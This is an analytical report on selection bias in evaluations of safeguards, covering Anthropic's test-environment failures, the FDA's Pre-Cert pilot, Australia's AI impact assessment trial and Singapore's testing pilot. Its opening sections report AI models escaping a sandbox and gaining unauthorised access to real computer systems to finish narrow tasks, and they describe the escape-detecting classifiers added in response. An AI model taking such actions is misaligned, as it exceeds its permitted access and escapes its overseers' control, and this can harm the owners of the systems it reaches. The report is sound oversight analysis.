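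### Testing environments with internet access

Anthropic overlooked another access route in its cybersecurity tests. To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, testers give it practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that normally has no internet connection. The isolation is especially important because testers turn off the model's cybersecurity safeguards to see its full ability.

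On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox during a test. Anthropic began checking its own test transcripts two days later, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside testing environment had an open internet connection by mistake, so these models did not need to escape. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no connection, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

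In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. He wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is not a usable failure rate, because it is unclear what the runs include. Casar refers to 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, whereas thezvi treats the same number as the runs in which a model had unintended internet access. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test the number covered. There may also have been more than three incidents, since CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) links to a video about a fourth hacking incident.

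On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a similar case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had not overlooked an access route.

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it made changes:

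- A new classifier watches for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- High-risk internal tests moved to more strongly isolated environments.
- Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must commit to new practices. They should check the isolation before every test, state in the instructions what is off limits, and monitor the model continuously.

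Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests and found further configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

In April, before any of this came to light, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Much of the work protected systems that held customer data or the models themselves. Anthropic says the effort missed testing environments, and "third-party evaluations above all".

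### Whether the failures are evidence of selection bias

Both failures occurred outside the deployments that Anthropic had documented most thoroughly, as one would expect if developers test their safeguards where those safeguards work best. The contractor case fits especially well because, if the same setting had turned off the classifiers on Anthropic's own public service, the next batch of identical test prompts would probably have exposed it. An ordinary configuration mistake caused the gap, but it probably lasted so long because of the choice of which routes to check.

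However, Anthropic also reported long-running mistakes in training its flagship models, which it had good reason to watch closely. One was unintended training pressure on the models' written reasoning, which METR had asked about during the 2025 pilot. thezvi quotes the company's estimate that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Misconfigured filters also let unwanted transcripts into the training data for several generations of models.

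To show that failures are more common on neglected routes, someone would have to count failures on both kinds of route and know the total number of routes or runs of each kind. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. By Casar's account, the company did not answer.

Averages can also understate how much the selection bias from the contractor gap matters. For a safeguard against deliberate misuse, the weakest route can matter much more than the average. Suppose that the contractor platforms carried 1% of Anthropic's traffic (an invented figure) and that the classifiers blocked 99.7% of dangerous requests everywhere else. The average across all traffic would be 98.7%, so the published result would look only slightly too high. But attackers do not choose a route at random. An attacker who knew about the gap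 and could get a job with a vendor would have faced no classifiers.

### How unequal disclosure affects the evidence

These failures are public mainly because Anthropic chose to describe them. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI did release a full technical report on its sandbox incident on 26 August, but most known failures will still come from the companies that look hardest for them and publish most.

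An invented example illustrates how misleading such a list can be:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 10 | 40 |
| Share the company finds | 50% | 25% |
| Share of those it publishes | 100% | 10% |
| Known failures | 5 | 1 |

Company A appears to have five times as many failures as Company B, but it has a quarter as many.

The same problem affects the evidence on misuse. In September Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It added that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of such misuse on its platforms (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). The first published cases therefore involve Claude, but this does not mean people misuse Claude more than other models.

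Even a company as open as Anthropic chooses which incidents to publish. Before releasing the August report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to check the section on misalignment. The model's review said that the company had removed one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour and could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called these criticisms fair. thezvi found the report moderately reassuring, assuming the published failures were representative, but would have judged it quite differently if they were a small part of a much larger set.

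Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. OpenAI's disclosure in July had already led Anthropic to make such a check.

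## The FDA's trial of company certification with nine firms

Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose for themselves which models and settings to examine, but in the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot a regulator chose the participants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, picked nine companies in 2017 to help it develop a lighter way of regulating medical software, including software that uses AI. It ended the pilot in 2022 without certifying any company.

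### Judging the company instead of the product

The FDA reviews many medical devices one by one before they go on sale, under a legal framework from 1976. This process suits hardware better than software, which makers update often. *Fostering Medical Innovation* (2017), the FDA notice that announced the pilot, proposed examining the maker first. A company that had shown "a culture of quality and organizational excellence" could then launch some products without a review and others after a shorter one.

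The design had four parts:

- In an excellence appraisal, FDA staff would examine how the company designed, tested and maintained its software.
- A review determination would settle whether a particular product needed a review before sale.
- In a streamlined review, staff would look mainly at information specific to the product and rely on the appraisal for the rest.
- After launch, the company would share data on how the product performed in real use.

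Much of what a company submits for each product describes the same internal processes, so checking them once saves work for both the company and the FDA. But the approach depends on good processes reliably producing safe products, and a mistaken certificate would affect every product the company sold under it.

### The nine firms and the makers they stood for

The FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily from 103 applicants (Brennan, 2017, *Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected for FDA Digital Health Pilot*). Applicants needed a record of developing, testing and maintaining software to a high standard, supported by measurements. They also had to share those measurements, collect data on their products after launch and accept site visits. The FDA said it would take up to nine of the qualifying applicants, choosing those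 that "best match the selection criteria" and reflect a broad range of developers.

The FDA did get some variety among the nine firms, which it said included small startups and makers of both low-risk and high-risk products. MedCity News' *These 9 companies made it to the FDA's pilot digital health program* (2017) noted that one of them, Tidepool, was a non-profit that developed open-source tools for people with type 1 diabetes. Still, five of the nine were multinationals or, like Alphabet's Verily, belonged to one.

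The FDA hoped that certification might eventually cover all medical device software. The target population would then have included university spin-offs with a first product and no track record. These firms could not have met the pilot's entry conditions. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, pointed out that the appraisals themselves would probably put newcomers at a disadvantage, because established companies have more data.

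The FDA meant to certify only good companies, so its appraisal also had to turn others away. A trial in which every participant has a strong record provides little evidence of whether it would. Such a trial also makes it hard to check the programme's main premise, that excellent companies tend to make excellent products. To measure that link, the FDA needed companies of differing quality. The nine did vary in how mature their processes were, but the entry rules had excluded most of the relevant variation in quality.

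### Why there were nine

The FDA cited the Paperwork Reduction Act in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), to explain why it had stopped at nine firms. The Act requires US federal agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before putting identical questions to ten or more people or organisations.

The Act allowed a larger pilot, but the FDA would have needed approval first. It opened applications on 1 August 2017 and planned to start a month later, which left little time to get that approval. The FDA later invited other companies to volunteer as test cases, so more than nine firms were involved. In 2020, FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* complained that the number and type of these additional companies were unclear.

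### Why there were so few devices

Makers usually get a moderate-risk device onto the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which they show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If a low-risk or moderate-risk device has no such equivalent, its maker can file a De Novo request instead. The FDA decided to limit formal use of the Pre-Cert approach to De Novo requests at first because, as its *Software Precertification Program* (2019) explains, granting such a request gives it the legal power to attach rules called special controls to that type of device. It planned to write parts of the company appraisal into those rules.

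This gave the pilot a legal basis but left the FDA with "few devices". To qualify, a product had to come from one of a handful of companies, be new in kind, pose no more than moderate risk, and be ready to submit at the right time. The FDA's test plan also allowed for some 510(k) submissions, which staff would treat as if they followed an earlier Pre-Cert approval. The first product from the pilot, Pear's insomnia treatment Somryst, came in 2019, according to *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019).

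Another difficulty was that special controls apply to every later device of the same type, whoever makes it, so rules written for a few volunteers would also have bound their competitors. The FDA intended to let competitors meet the controls in other ways, but it still concluded that it could not test the approach on a broad sample of devices or limit the consequences to the pilot.

### The company appraisals

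Each early appraisal took three or four days. The FDA's team included experts in software, clinical medicine, product review, compliance and business operations, and ran the appraisal as a collaboration rather than an audit. The FDA and the company agreed beforehand on which products and departments to examine, and the company could prepare evidence and suggest measurements. This made the visits efficient, but it also allowed selection within each company, because a company may propose the products it manages best.

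The FDA started without fixed criteria because it did not want to constrain the process too early. The appraisals had no pass mark, so no company could fail them. The agency used the first visits to find out what good companies measure. From these visits, a public workshop, comments and published research, it drew 250 indicators and metrics, which it sorted into nine categories such as complaints, defects and security. The result was a useful catalogue of good practice but not a sufficient basis for certification, and the FDA acknowledged in 2022 that the appraisals had produced results too unspecific for regulatory decisions.

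In its mid-2019 update, the FDA wrote that it had "confirmed" that companies could demonstrate the elements it was looking for, and that these elements gave a comprehensive view of the companies' abilities. The head of its devices centre was more cautious that September. In *U.S. FDA Update*, Shuren (2019) told other regulators that the appraisal results "suggest" this, but that the FDA needed more appraisals to reach firm conclusions.

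### The 2019 test on old submissions

By May 2019 the FDA had also tried the lighter review on products it had already assessed in full. Staff wrote a mock appraisal summary based on their visits to the nine firms and on public comments. They then extracted the parts that a streamlined review would use from earlier submissions, which Mulero says were picked at random from different product areas. Reviewers with software experience read the summary and the extracts and judged whether they could reach a regulatory decision.

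The reviewers generally reported that they could. The FDA concluded that the two documents together could be enough for a review before sale, and Mulero's article was headlined "FDA Validates Streamlined Review".

Choosing the submissions at random was a strength. But the appraisal summary did not describe the company behind each product. It drew on firms the FDA had picked for their record of quality, so a careless maker's product would have come with the same reassuring background. The reviewers also judged usability, reporting whether they had enough information to decide. The FDA's update gave no figure for how often their decisions matched the original ones.

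The FDA's account three years later was less encouraging. Reviewers could work with a detailed report, or with a bare statement that a company was certified, provided nobody expected them to examine the basis for it. High-level summaries "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not taken part in the appraisals. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, warned that writing a detailed report might be as burdensome as preparing the documents it was supposed to replace.

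### Tests on new submissions

The plan for new products was more rigorous. Under a second document from January 2019, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019), an independent FDA team would assess a shortened package with some of the company's software documents hidden. The team could ask to see particular items if it found gaps. The FDA would base its official decision on the full submission, so no patient would depend on the experimental review, and would then compare the two reviews.

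The trial's standard for success was weaker than its design. The FDA would consider the model confirmed once it stopped changing over several submissions, but a stable model can still miss faults. The plan also treated the outcome as known, stating that by the end the FDA "will have demonstrated" that the new process met the legal requirements.

The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that the appraisals added useful context, but that reviewers varied in which hidden documents they needed to reach an outcome comparable with a normal review. The agency planned to get more test cases by reusing submissions it had already authorised, which would have introduced another selection problem. If every product in a test has already earned approval, a reviewer who approves everything gets a perfect score, and the test cannot show whether a lighter review would let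 a dangerous product through.

### What the FDA concluded in 2022

The FDA announced in September 2022 that its approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law and that a new system would need legislation. It also concluded that appraising the company could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency could not yet identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

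The wording about moderate-risk devices leaves open whether an appraisal might be enough for some of them. Lenz read it as suggesting that these devices still need a review before sale, no matter how good the company that makes them is. The FDA still thought that appraisals could shorten reviews by covering matters common to a company's products.

### What the law explains and what selection explains

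Several things limited the pilot, and a more representative group of companies would have fixed only one of them.

| Limitation | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Nine main participants | The approval rule for questioning ten or more parties |
| Few devices to test | The restriction to De Novo requests, made worse by the small number of firms |
| Information that was hard to compare between firms | The FDA could not require more than existing law did, so firms volunteered different things |
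| Little evidence about weak or inexperienced companies | The requirement for a record of quality |
| Appraisals too unspecific for decisions | The FDA's choice to begin without fixed criteria |
| Clinical and cybersecurity reviews still needed | The variety of devices and of the tests they require |

The legal cap on numbers and the choice of strong companies weakened the evidence in different ways. Even if the FDA had drawn nine makers by lottery and the process had worked at all nine, the true failure rate across all makers could still have been as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Choosing makers with strong records added selection bias to this uncertainty from the small sample. The Paperwork Reduction Act did not require the FDA to choose the best matches, and the agency could have given two or three of the nine places to companies with weaker records.

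The choice of firms does little to explain why the pilot ended. The attorney Bradley Merrill Thompson told Al-Faruque that he had warned the FDA for years that it lacked legal authority. He said the agency should have known from the start that the programme was not feasible. However, the FDA had said in January 2019 that the pilot would help it judge whether to seek new powers.

The selection of firms with excellent records makes the FDA's main negative finding more convincing. If appraising these companies cannot replace a clinical review, appraising ordinary ones is even less likely to. Good results from these nine firms would have been much harder to generalise to other companies.

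### The FDA's defence

In March 2018 Bakul Patel, the FDA's digital health director, said he regretted calling the programme a pilot. *CDRH to Open Digital Health Pre-Cert Program to More Companies* (Mulero, 2018) reported that he considered it a development programme that the agency was creating with companies and other experts. He also warned that if the scope grew too large, "we won't be able to get off the ground". In *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, a page of answers to common questions, the FDA described the pilot as an exploration and stressed that every product still went through the normal process.

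Choosing careful developers was reasonable for the first two years, when the FDA wanted to learn what careful software development looks like. A struggling company would have had less to teach. The choice is harder to defend from 2019, when the FDA published a test plan. The main purpose of the test was to find out whether the new process gave the FDA an equivalent basis to its existing reviews for judging safety and effectiveness. This required a wider range of companies, but the FDA kept the ones it had chosen for the earlier purpose. However, it published the test's limitations and left the existing reviews in place instead of relying on the results, so any overconfidence in 2019 did not weaken regulation.

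### How the FDA chooses participants now

The FDA announced its next large digital health pilot in December 2025 (*Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2025). TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a payment model for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. ACCESS ties payments for managing chronic disease to patients' results. A device maker in TEMPO can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale, while ACCESS providers use its device.

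| | Pre-Cert, 2017 | TEMPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | Up to nine | Up to about ten in each of four clinical areas |
| Location | No restriction | Based in the United States, to make oversight easier |
| Company's record | Existing record of quality required | All sizes, types and levels of maturity welcome |
| Product risk | Low and high | No potential for serious risk to patients |
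| Main evidence | Company processes and measurements | Real-world data on patients' results |

Makers could volunteer for the FDA's TEMPO pilot from 2 January 2026. The FDA then asks a varied selection of them for more information. *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* lists safety data, details of the maker's quality system, performance goals and a statistical analysis plan as useful material. Asking for goals and an analysis plan at the outset corrects one of Pre-Cert's weaknesses. TEMPO also has more places than Pre-Cert, which suggests that the Paperwork Reduction Act need not limit a pilot to nine firms. For TEMPO, the FDA refers to sets of questions that the Office of Management and Budget has already approved, although it cited similar approvals for Pre-Cert in 2017.

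The FDA announced the first participant, the glucose-monitoring company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. By 21 August SonderMind, Limbic and Cadence Solutions had joined, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Limbic's AI voice agent, which delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, and Cadence's blood pressure tool both use generative AI. Four companies are too few to show whether the FDA will get the breadth it wants.

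TEMPO no longer requires a strong record but selects on risk. Good results would support lighter rules for low-risk devices used under a clinician's supervision, but would be much weaker evidence about a device whose errors could seriously injure someone. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for their intended uses. The data should help to answer that, provided the analysis includes participants that leave early. Medicare's administrators can remove organisations from ACCESS for poor results, so an average of only those that remain would look better than the full group's.

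## Australia's trial of an AI impact assessment in 21 agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on digital policy, tried out an AI impact assessment in late 2024. Unlike the FDA, which chose companies with strong records for its pilot, the DTA accepted volunteer agencies without requiring a strong record. They varied in size, and some had not yet adopted any AI. But the agencies chose which of their projects to assess, and their own officials rated each project's risk. They could skip most of the assessment for projects rated low-risk.

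### How the draft assessment worked

A government taskforce with staff from 12 agencies wrote the draft to help officials check a specific use of AI against Australia's AI Ethics Principles. The draft had 11 sections, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* describes as two stages.

The first three sections were a threshold check. An assessing officer described the project's purpose and expected benefits, considered alternatives without AI, and rated a list of risks as low, medium or high. If the officer and an executive sponsor were satisfied that every risk was low, the assessment ended and the project could go ahead, as the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) explained when it announced the trial.

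If a project received even one medium or high rating, officials had to complete eight more sections, documenting how they would measure fairness, test the system, protect privacy and let people challenge decisions, among other things. The last section had the strictest checks, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Internal review and next steps* sets out. A qualified legal adviser had to declare in writing whether the use met legal requirements, and a governance body inside the agency had to review the main risks. If any risk was still high after that, the agency had to consider an outside review.

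Officers rated each risk after allowing for planned safeguards that nobody had yet examined. An officer who expected human reviewers to catch a system's mistakes could therefore rate the risk as low, and would then never reach the sections on how that review would work.

### Who took part

The 21 agencies ranged from very large operational bodies to small specialised ones. Some had run AI systems for years. Four joined in October, after the trial had begun, because they had heard about it and asked to take part. This is a broader mix than the FDA's nine companies, and there is no sign that the DTA favoured agencies likely to do well.

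The agencies that volunteered may still have been more interested in AI governance than the others. In audits for 2023–24, 56 public bodies reported using AI, but only 36 had policies on governing it and 15 had policies on AI assurance, according to the law firm Mallesons' *AI governance in government*. The number of those 15 that joined the trial is not public.

The DTA asked participants to put real projects through the assessment, complete a survey after each one, and attend interviews midway and at the end. It planned a two-month trial but extended it to three months. In emails to the Australian Taxation Office, later released (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025), it said that only the surveys were compulsory and that participants could keep assessments of sensitive projects to themselves. The assessments it saw were therefore more likely to cover projects that agencies were willing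 to share.

By October, some agencies had been unable to complete the whole process, often because their projects were at too early a stage or had low ratings. The DTA encouraged them to try the later sections anyway, on a hypothetical project if necessary. This was a practical way to find confusing questions, but an official assessing a hypothetical project does not have to get a lawyer's approval or delay a launch.

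### The 43 use cases

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* gives the full count:

| How far the assessment went | Use cases |
|---|---|
| Ended at the threshold check | 22 |
| Went on to some of the eight further sections | 14 |
| Agency did not specify | 7 |
| Total | 43 |

Officials rated two of the 43 as high risk. The DTA did not publish the number rated medium, and readers cannot work it out from the 14 extended assessments because some agencies also did these for low-risk projects as an exercise.

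Participation was uneven. Ten agencies reported one assessment each and one reported none, while the two most active agencies contributed 13 between them. (The published breakdown by agency adds up to 42, one short of the stated total.)

None of the 14 extended assessments completed every section. None obtained the legal review. A handful reached the internal governance body, but none secured its approval. Comments on these steps came mostly from people who had read the questions but not completed them. The draft also required agencies to reassess a project after a major change, but no project changed enough during the trial to trigger this. The trial therefore did not test the steps with the most power to stop an unlawful or dangerous project.

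Most of the projects were early explorations that did not use or produce sensitive data, and only a handful were already in operation. Yet the government had many working AI systems. The Australian National Audit Office found that the tax office alone had 43 AI models in production in May 2024, as many as there were use cases in the whole trial. In August 2024, just before the trial started, 74% of the tax office's models in production lacked completed data ethics assessments. The tax office planned only two assessments in the trial and completed one. One use case may involve several models, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they still show how little of the government's existing AI the trial covered.

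### What the surveys measured

The DTA received 23 surveys from 16 agencies, and the answers were mostly favourable. The middle column below shows the DTA's published percentages as numbers of surveys.

| Answer | Surveys, out of 23 | Fewest possible among the ten on extended assessments |
|---|---|---|
| The process was useful for ensuring responsible use of AI | 13 | 0 |
| The questions were clear or very clear | 16 | 3 |
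| The guidance was helpful or very helpful | 20 | 7 |
| The assessment identified risks that existing processes would have missed | 15 | 2 |

The right-hand column is there because 13 of the 23 surveys concerned assessments that ended at the threshold check, and the DTA published the answers for both groups together. In total, 13 respondents called the process useful. They could be all 13 who stopped at the threshold check and none of the ten who went further, or all ten who went further and only three of the others. The published figures are therefore little help in judging how officials with riskier projects experienced the process, although the rules would require the later sections mainly for such projects.

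About 41% of respondents said that the assessment had led to changes in their project. This less prominent answer may be the most informative, because it suggests that the assessment did more than produce paperwork. However, the DTA did not publish what the changes were or whether they made anyone safer. The DTA had set out to test the process of completing the assessment, so its evidence is mainly about usability.

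The surveys also could not detect the assessment's most serious kind of failure, a risk that both the questions and the officials missed. Officials could report only the risks they knew about. Participants similarly told the DTA in interviews that assessing officers "don't know what they don't know".

In its full report, the DTA acknowledged that the trial was short and had few participants, that five agencies returned no survey and that no extended assessments were completed. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions. The DTA left these warnings out of its public announcement on 17 November 2025, in which it said the trial had found the tool to be "a strong foundation" for assessing AI impacts and risks (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). The announcement mentioned the 21 agencies but not the unfinished assessments, so readers had to follow the link to the report to learn that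 nobody had completed the process for a risky project.

### Why so few risky projects appeared

The DTA offered several possible reasons for the small number of risky projects and the lack of completed assessments. These reasons have different implications for how widely the results apply.

Assessments were unfinished because the trial lasted only three months. AI projects often take many months to develop and approve, and participants reported that legal teams usually need at least several weeks to give advice, so the trial was likely to end before that advice arrived. The short trial doesn't by itself explain why officials rated so many projects as low risk.

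Limited staff may explain part of that. The trial was voluntary, and urgent work took priority. The DTA thought that some agencies might have had other suitable projects but lacked the resources to assess them. In nearly 90% of the surveys, respondents reported completing the form in five working days or less, but one complicated case took more than 20 working days and involved more than 20 officials. Agencies short of staff therefore have a good reason to choose simple projects, which will tend to dominate any trial where participants choose the projects and do the assessments themselves.

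Alternatively, the participating agencies may have been doing little that was risky, in which case the sample represented them accurately. Participants said their agencies were reluctant to take on higher-risk AI because they feared causing harm or damaging their reputation. The DTA acknowledged, however, that agencies outside the trial might already be using more complex systems.

The most worrying explanation is that officials rated some risky projects as low risk because they did not understand the risks. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) listed this only as a possibility, but the feedback it collected supports this explanation. In its summary of the interviews and surveys, the DTA reported that less experienced officers tended to underrate or overlook risks they were unaware of. Participants found the ratings too subjective, and in 43% of the surveys they named the risk assessment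 as particularly challenging.

Self-rating can lead a trial to understate both the amount of risk and the difficulty of assessing it. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten of the 43 projects were medium or high risk but officials recognised only five of them. The trial would appear to contain half as many risky projects as it did. The five that went on to the later sections would also come from the officials who were better at recognising risk, and they would probably find those sections easier than their colleagues would.

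A specialist could have measured how often low ratings were mistaken by independently rating some of the 22 projects that stopped at the threshold check. The DTA published no such comparison, so the error rate is unknown.

US agencies also classify their own AI systems. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses of AI in its latest inventory, more than any other agency listed by Government Executive (2026). It classed only two as "high-impact", the category that requires stronger risk management, while the federal government as a whole reported 445 high-impact uses. The news site FedScoop wrote that the low number raised questions about the department's governance, but that it was unclear from the inventory whether the department had misclassified anything. A low count may mean that an agency's projects are safe or that its officials rate risk leniently, and readers cannot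 tell which from the count alone.

### Whether the trial was evidence against central oversight

One of the trial's aims was to help the government decide whether a central body should oversee high-risk uses of AI. The DTA concluded that the trial "did not provide strong evidence to support" such a body, because agencies had reported only two high-risk assessments. It added that the question might be worth revisiting if the number of riskier projects grew.

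Two cases are not strong evidence either way on whether a central body is needed, so this is literally correct. But a busy minister or official could easily take it to mean that the body is unnecessary.

Even if the 43 projects had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of high-risk projects would run from about 0.6% to 16%, or 6 to 158 of every 1,000 projects. A central body might handle six cases a year with a part-time committee, but 158 would need permanent staff. The sample was not random, because agencies chose the projects. Most projects were also at an early stage, and officials rated them after allowing for planned safeguards. Most of these known distortions would lower the count of high-risk projects.

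Because the sample was tilted towards simple projects, finding few high-risk ones shows very little. If it had still contained many, the case for central oversight would have been strong.

The value of central review depends on more than the number of high-risk projects. It is greater when a single mistake could do great harm and the responsible agency is unlikely to notice it. If high-risk projects are rare, that could even strengthen the case for central review, because an agency that handles one every few years has little chance to build expertise. But a central body adds delay and knows less about an agency's work than the agency does, and some large agencies in the trial already had extensive review processes that the draft partly duplicated. To weigh these arguments, the government needed to know how well agencies reviewed high-risk projects on their own. The trial could not show this,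 because no extended assessment got through internal review.

### What the government adopted

The government went ahead with central oversight, even though the trial's weak inference had called that safeguard into question. On 21 November 2025, four days after announcing the trial's results, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) wrote that impact assessments would become mandatory and that high-risk uses would go to a new AI Review Committee.

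The updated policy took effect on 15 December 2025. It applies to all non-corporate federal bodies except defence and the national intelligence community (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing new projects that fall within its scope. By 30 April 2027, they must also deal with AI systems they already use, under the requirements in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. Some trial participants had objected to assessing dozens of existing systems retrospectively. The trial included few such systems, so it gave little indication of how much work this would involve.

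The finished tool has 12 sections, with the threshold check in the first four. Several parts differ from the draft:

| Part | Draft | Evidence from the trial | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | Made after allowing for planned safeguards | Officials found it subjective, and some underrated risks | Made before adding any new safeguards |
| Legal check | Written declaration by a legal adviser | No project obtained one | Agency records the relevant laws and whether it sought advice |
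| Reassessment | After a major change or on moving to a new stage of development | No project needed one | Compulsory after a major change, with a review at least every 12 months for high-risk uses |
| Central review | None | Two high-risk projects | Committee gives non-binding advice |

The new risk rating has the best support from the trial. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), officers rate the likelihood and consequences of eight kinds of risk, assuming only that standard controls are in place. They choose the higher rating if they are unsure, and the highest of the eight becomes the overall rating. An officer can no longer rate a project as low risk by relying on a new, unchecked safeguard.

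The assessing officer's own risk ratings still determine whether a project gets the full assessment. If a risk is rated medium or high, the officer may change the project's scope or function until every risk is low. This is often good, since a narrower project may be safer. But it also gives officers a reason to describe a project narrowly, because a low rating lets them skip eight further sections. An approving officer has to agree with the rating, which helps only if that person understands AI risks better than the assessing officer.

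After the trial, the DTA considered a checklist of features that would automatically raise a project above low risk. Its published guidance says that areas such as recruitment, law enforcement and health need particular care, but that uses in these areas are not automatically high-risk. New South Wales has gone further by automatically classing public chatbots that collect sensitive personal information as high-risk, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. The state's framework generates the rating from an agency's answers, so the agency cannot complete the assessment and then decide that it needs to do nothing more, as Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* points out. Officials can still answer wrongly, but it is easier to tell whether a chatbot collects sensitive information than to judge how likely it is to cause harm.

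The DTA changed the legal check without having seen it work. In an email released by the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), Services Australia, which delivers welfare payments, had recommended deleting the declaration. It argued that the promise that "all legal requirements are met" was unclear, and that a lawyer could not vouch for a project whose legal risks depended on whether other staff followed the advice. These objections are substantial and do not depend on how the DTA chose the test cases. Nobody obtained a declaration in three months, but this is weak evidence that the step was unworkable, because legal advice on complex projects can take much of that time. The current version is easier to complete, but it removes a point at which a lawyer could formally refuse to approve a project. The guidance still says that agencies should obtain legal advice before using AI to automate a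 decision under an Act.

Reassessment became compulsory even though no agency had tried it. Participants doubted that a review at every stage of development would be practical, and the DTA now focuses on major changes to a project's scope, use or operation. Agencies must decide for themselves what counts as a major change, so reassessment depends on the same kind of judgement that caused trouble in the threshold check.

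### How projects reach the new committee

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the committee's six members on 22 June 2026, with its chief executive as chair. The committee advises on new projects before launch if their risk is still high after safeguards, or if the agency considers them especially sensitive, complex or novel. It can also review serious incidents after the agency has finished its own response.

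Referral therefore depends on a project's risk rating after safeguards are taken into account, as the threshold check did during the trial. If an agency rates a project as high risk before safeguards and medium risk after them, it must report the project to the DTA once it has decided to deploy it, but it does not have to send it to the committee. This rule is likely to miss projects whose owners have too much faith in their safeguards, and some of these may be among the projects most in need of a second opinion.

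Western Australia has a partial remedy. According to the WA Government, its AI board reviews projects whose risk is medium or higher after safeguards, and any project that costs more than $5 million or receives money from a particular state fund. An official cannot bring a project below the cost limit by being optimistic about its safeguards, but cost is a poor measure of risk because a cheap system can do serious harm.

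The federal committee is also starting with a small trial. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* sets out a plan to review one or two high-risk projects in late 2026 and to start reviewing all high-risk projects by early 2027. Reviewing one or two cases can show whether the committee's procedures work at all, but it can't show how many projects agencies fail to refer.

### How Singapore's entry rules differed

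Singapore's 2025 pilot excluded proofs of concept, so it avoided the early experiments that dominated Australia's sample, but its rules favoured other kinds of case. The last two rules in the table come from the sandbox that the AI Verify Foundation later set up.

| Entry rule | Bias it invites |
|---|---|
| The application is live or on its way to going live | Misses projects that their owners abandoned, perhaps because they were unsafe |
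| It uses a large language model or similar | Misses older predictive systems, such as those that score people for fraud |
| An outside firm tests it | Favours confident owners who are willing to share access |
| Tests cover technical behaviour, not compliance with a process | Misses organisational failures, such as staff who ignore warnings |
| Testers examine the whole application, not just the model | Favours owners who can give access to their data and systems |
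| The case adds something new to the organisers' knowledge | Favours unusual applications over common ones |
| Participants publish a case study or report | Favours owners with a presentable story |

The AI Verify Foundation drew four general recommendations from the pilot's results: testers should concentrate on the risks that matter in their particular setting, expect to create their own test data, examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and be careful when using language models as judges. The government's Starter Kit, which originally covered four risks, now also covers harm to health and safety, lack of human oversight and breaches of regulations.

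Selection bias does little to weaken this kind of advice. A single bank or hospital can show that a standard benchmark may miss an application's own risks, just as a few Australian officials could show that people sometimes underrate risk. Selection bias is a much bigger problem for estimates of how often something happens. Using Singapore's 17 volunteers to predict how many applications elsewhere would pass the same tests, or what the testing would cost, would be the same kind of mistake as using Australia's two high-risk cases to decide how much oversight the government needs.

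## Hospital AI review at Stanford and across the United States

The organisers in Singapore and Australia knew little about the organisations that stayed out of their trials. More is known about US hospitals because the American Hospital Association surveys them about their technology. In 2023 and 2024 it asked whether they had checked their AI models. The results make it possible to compare Stanford Health Care, a Californian academic hospital system that designed its own review framework, with the thousands of hospitals that might copy it.

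### How a FURM assessment works

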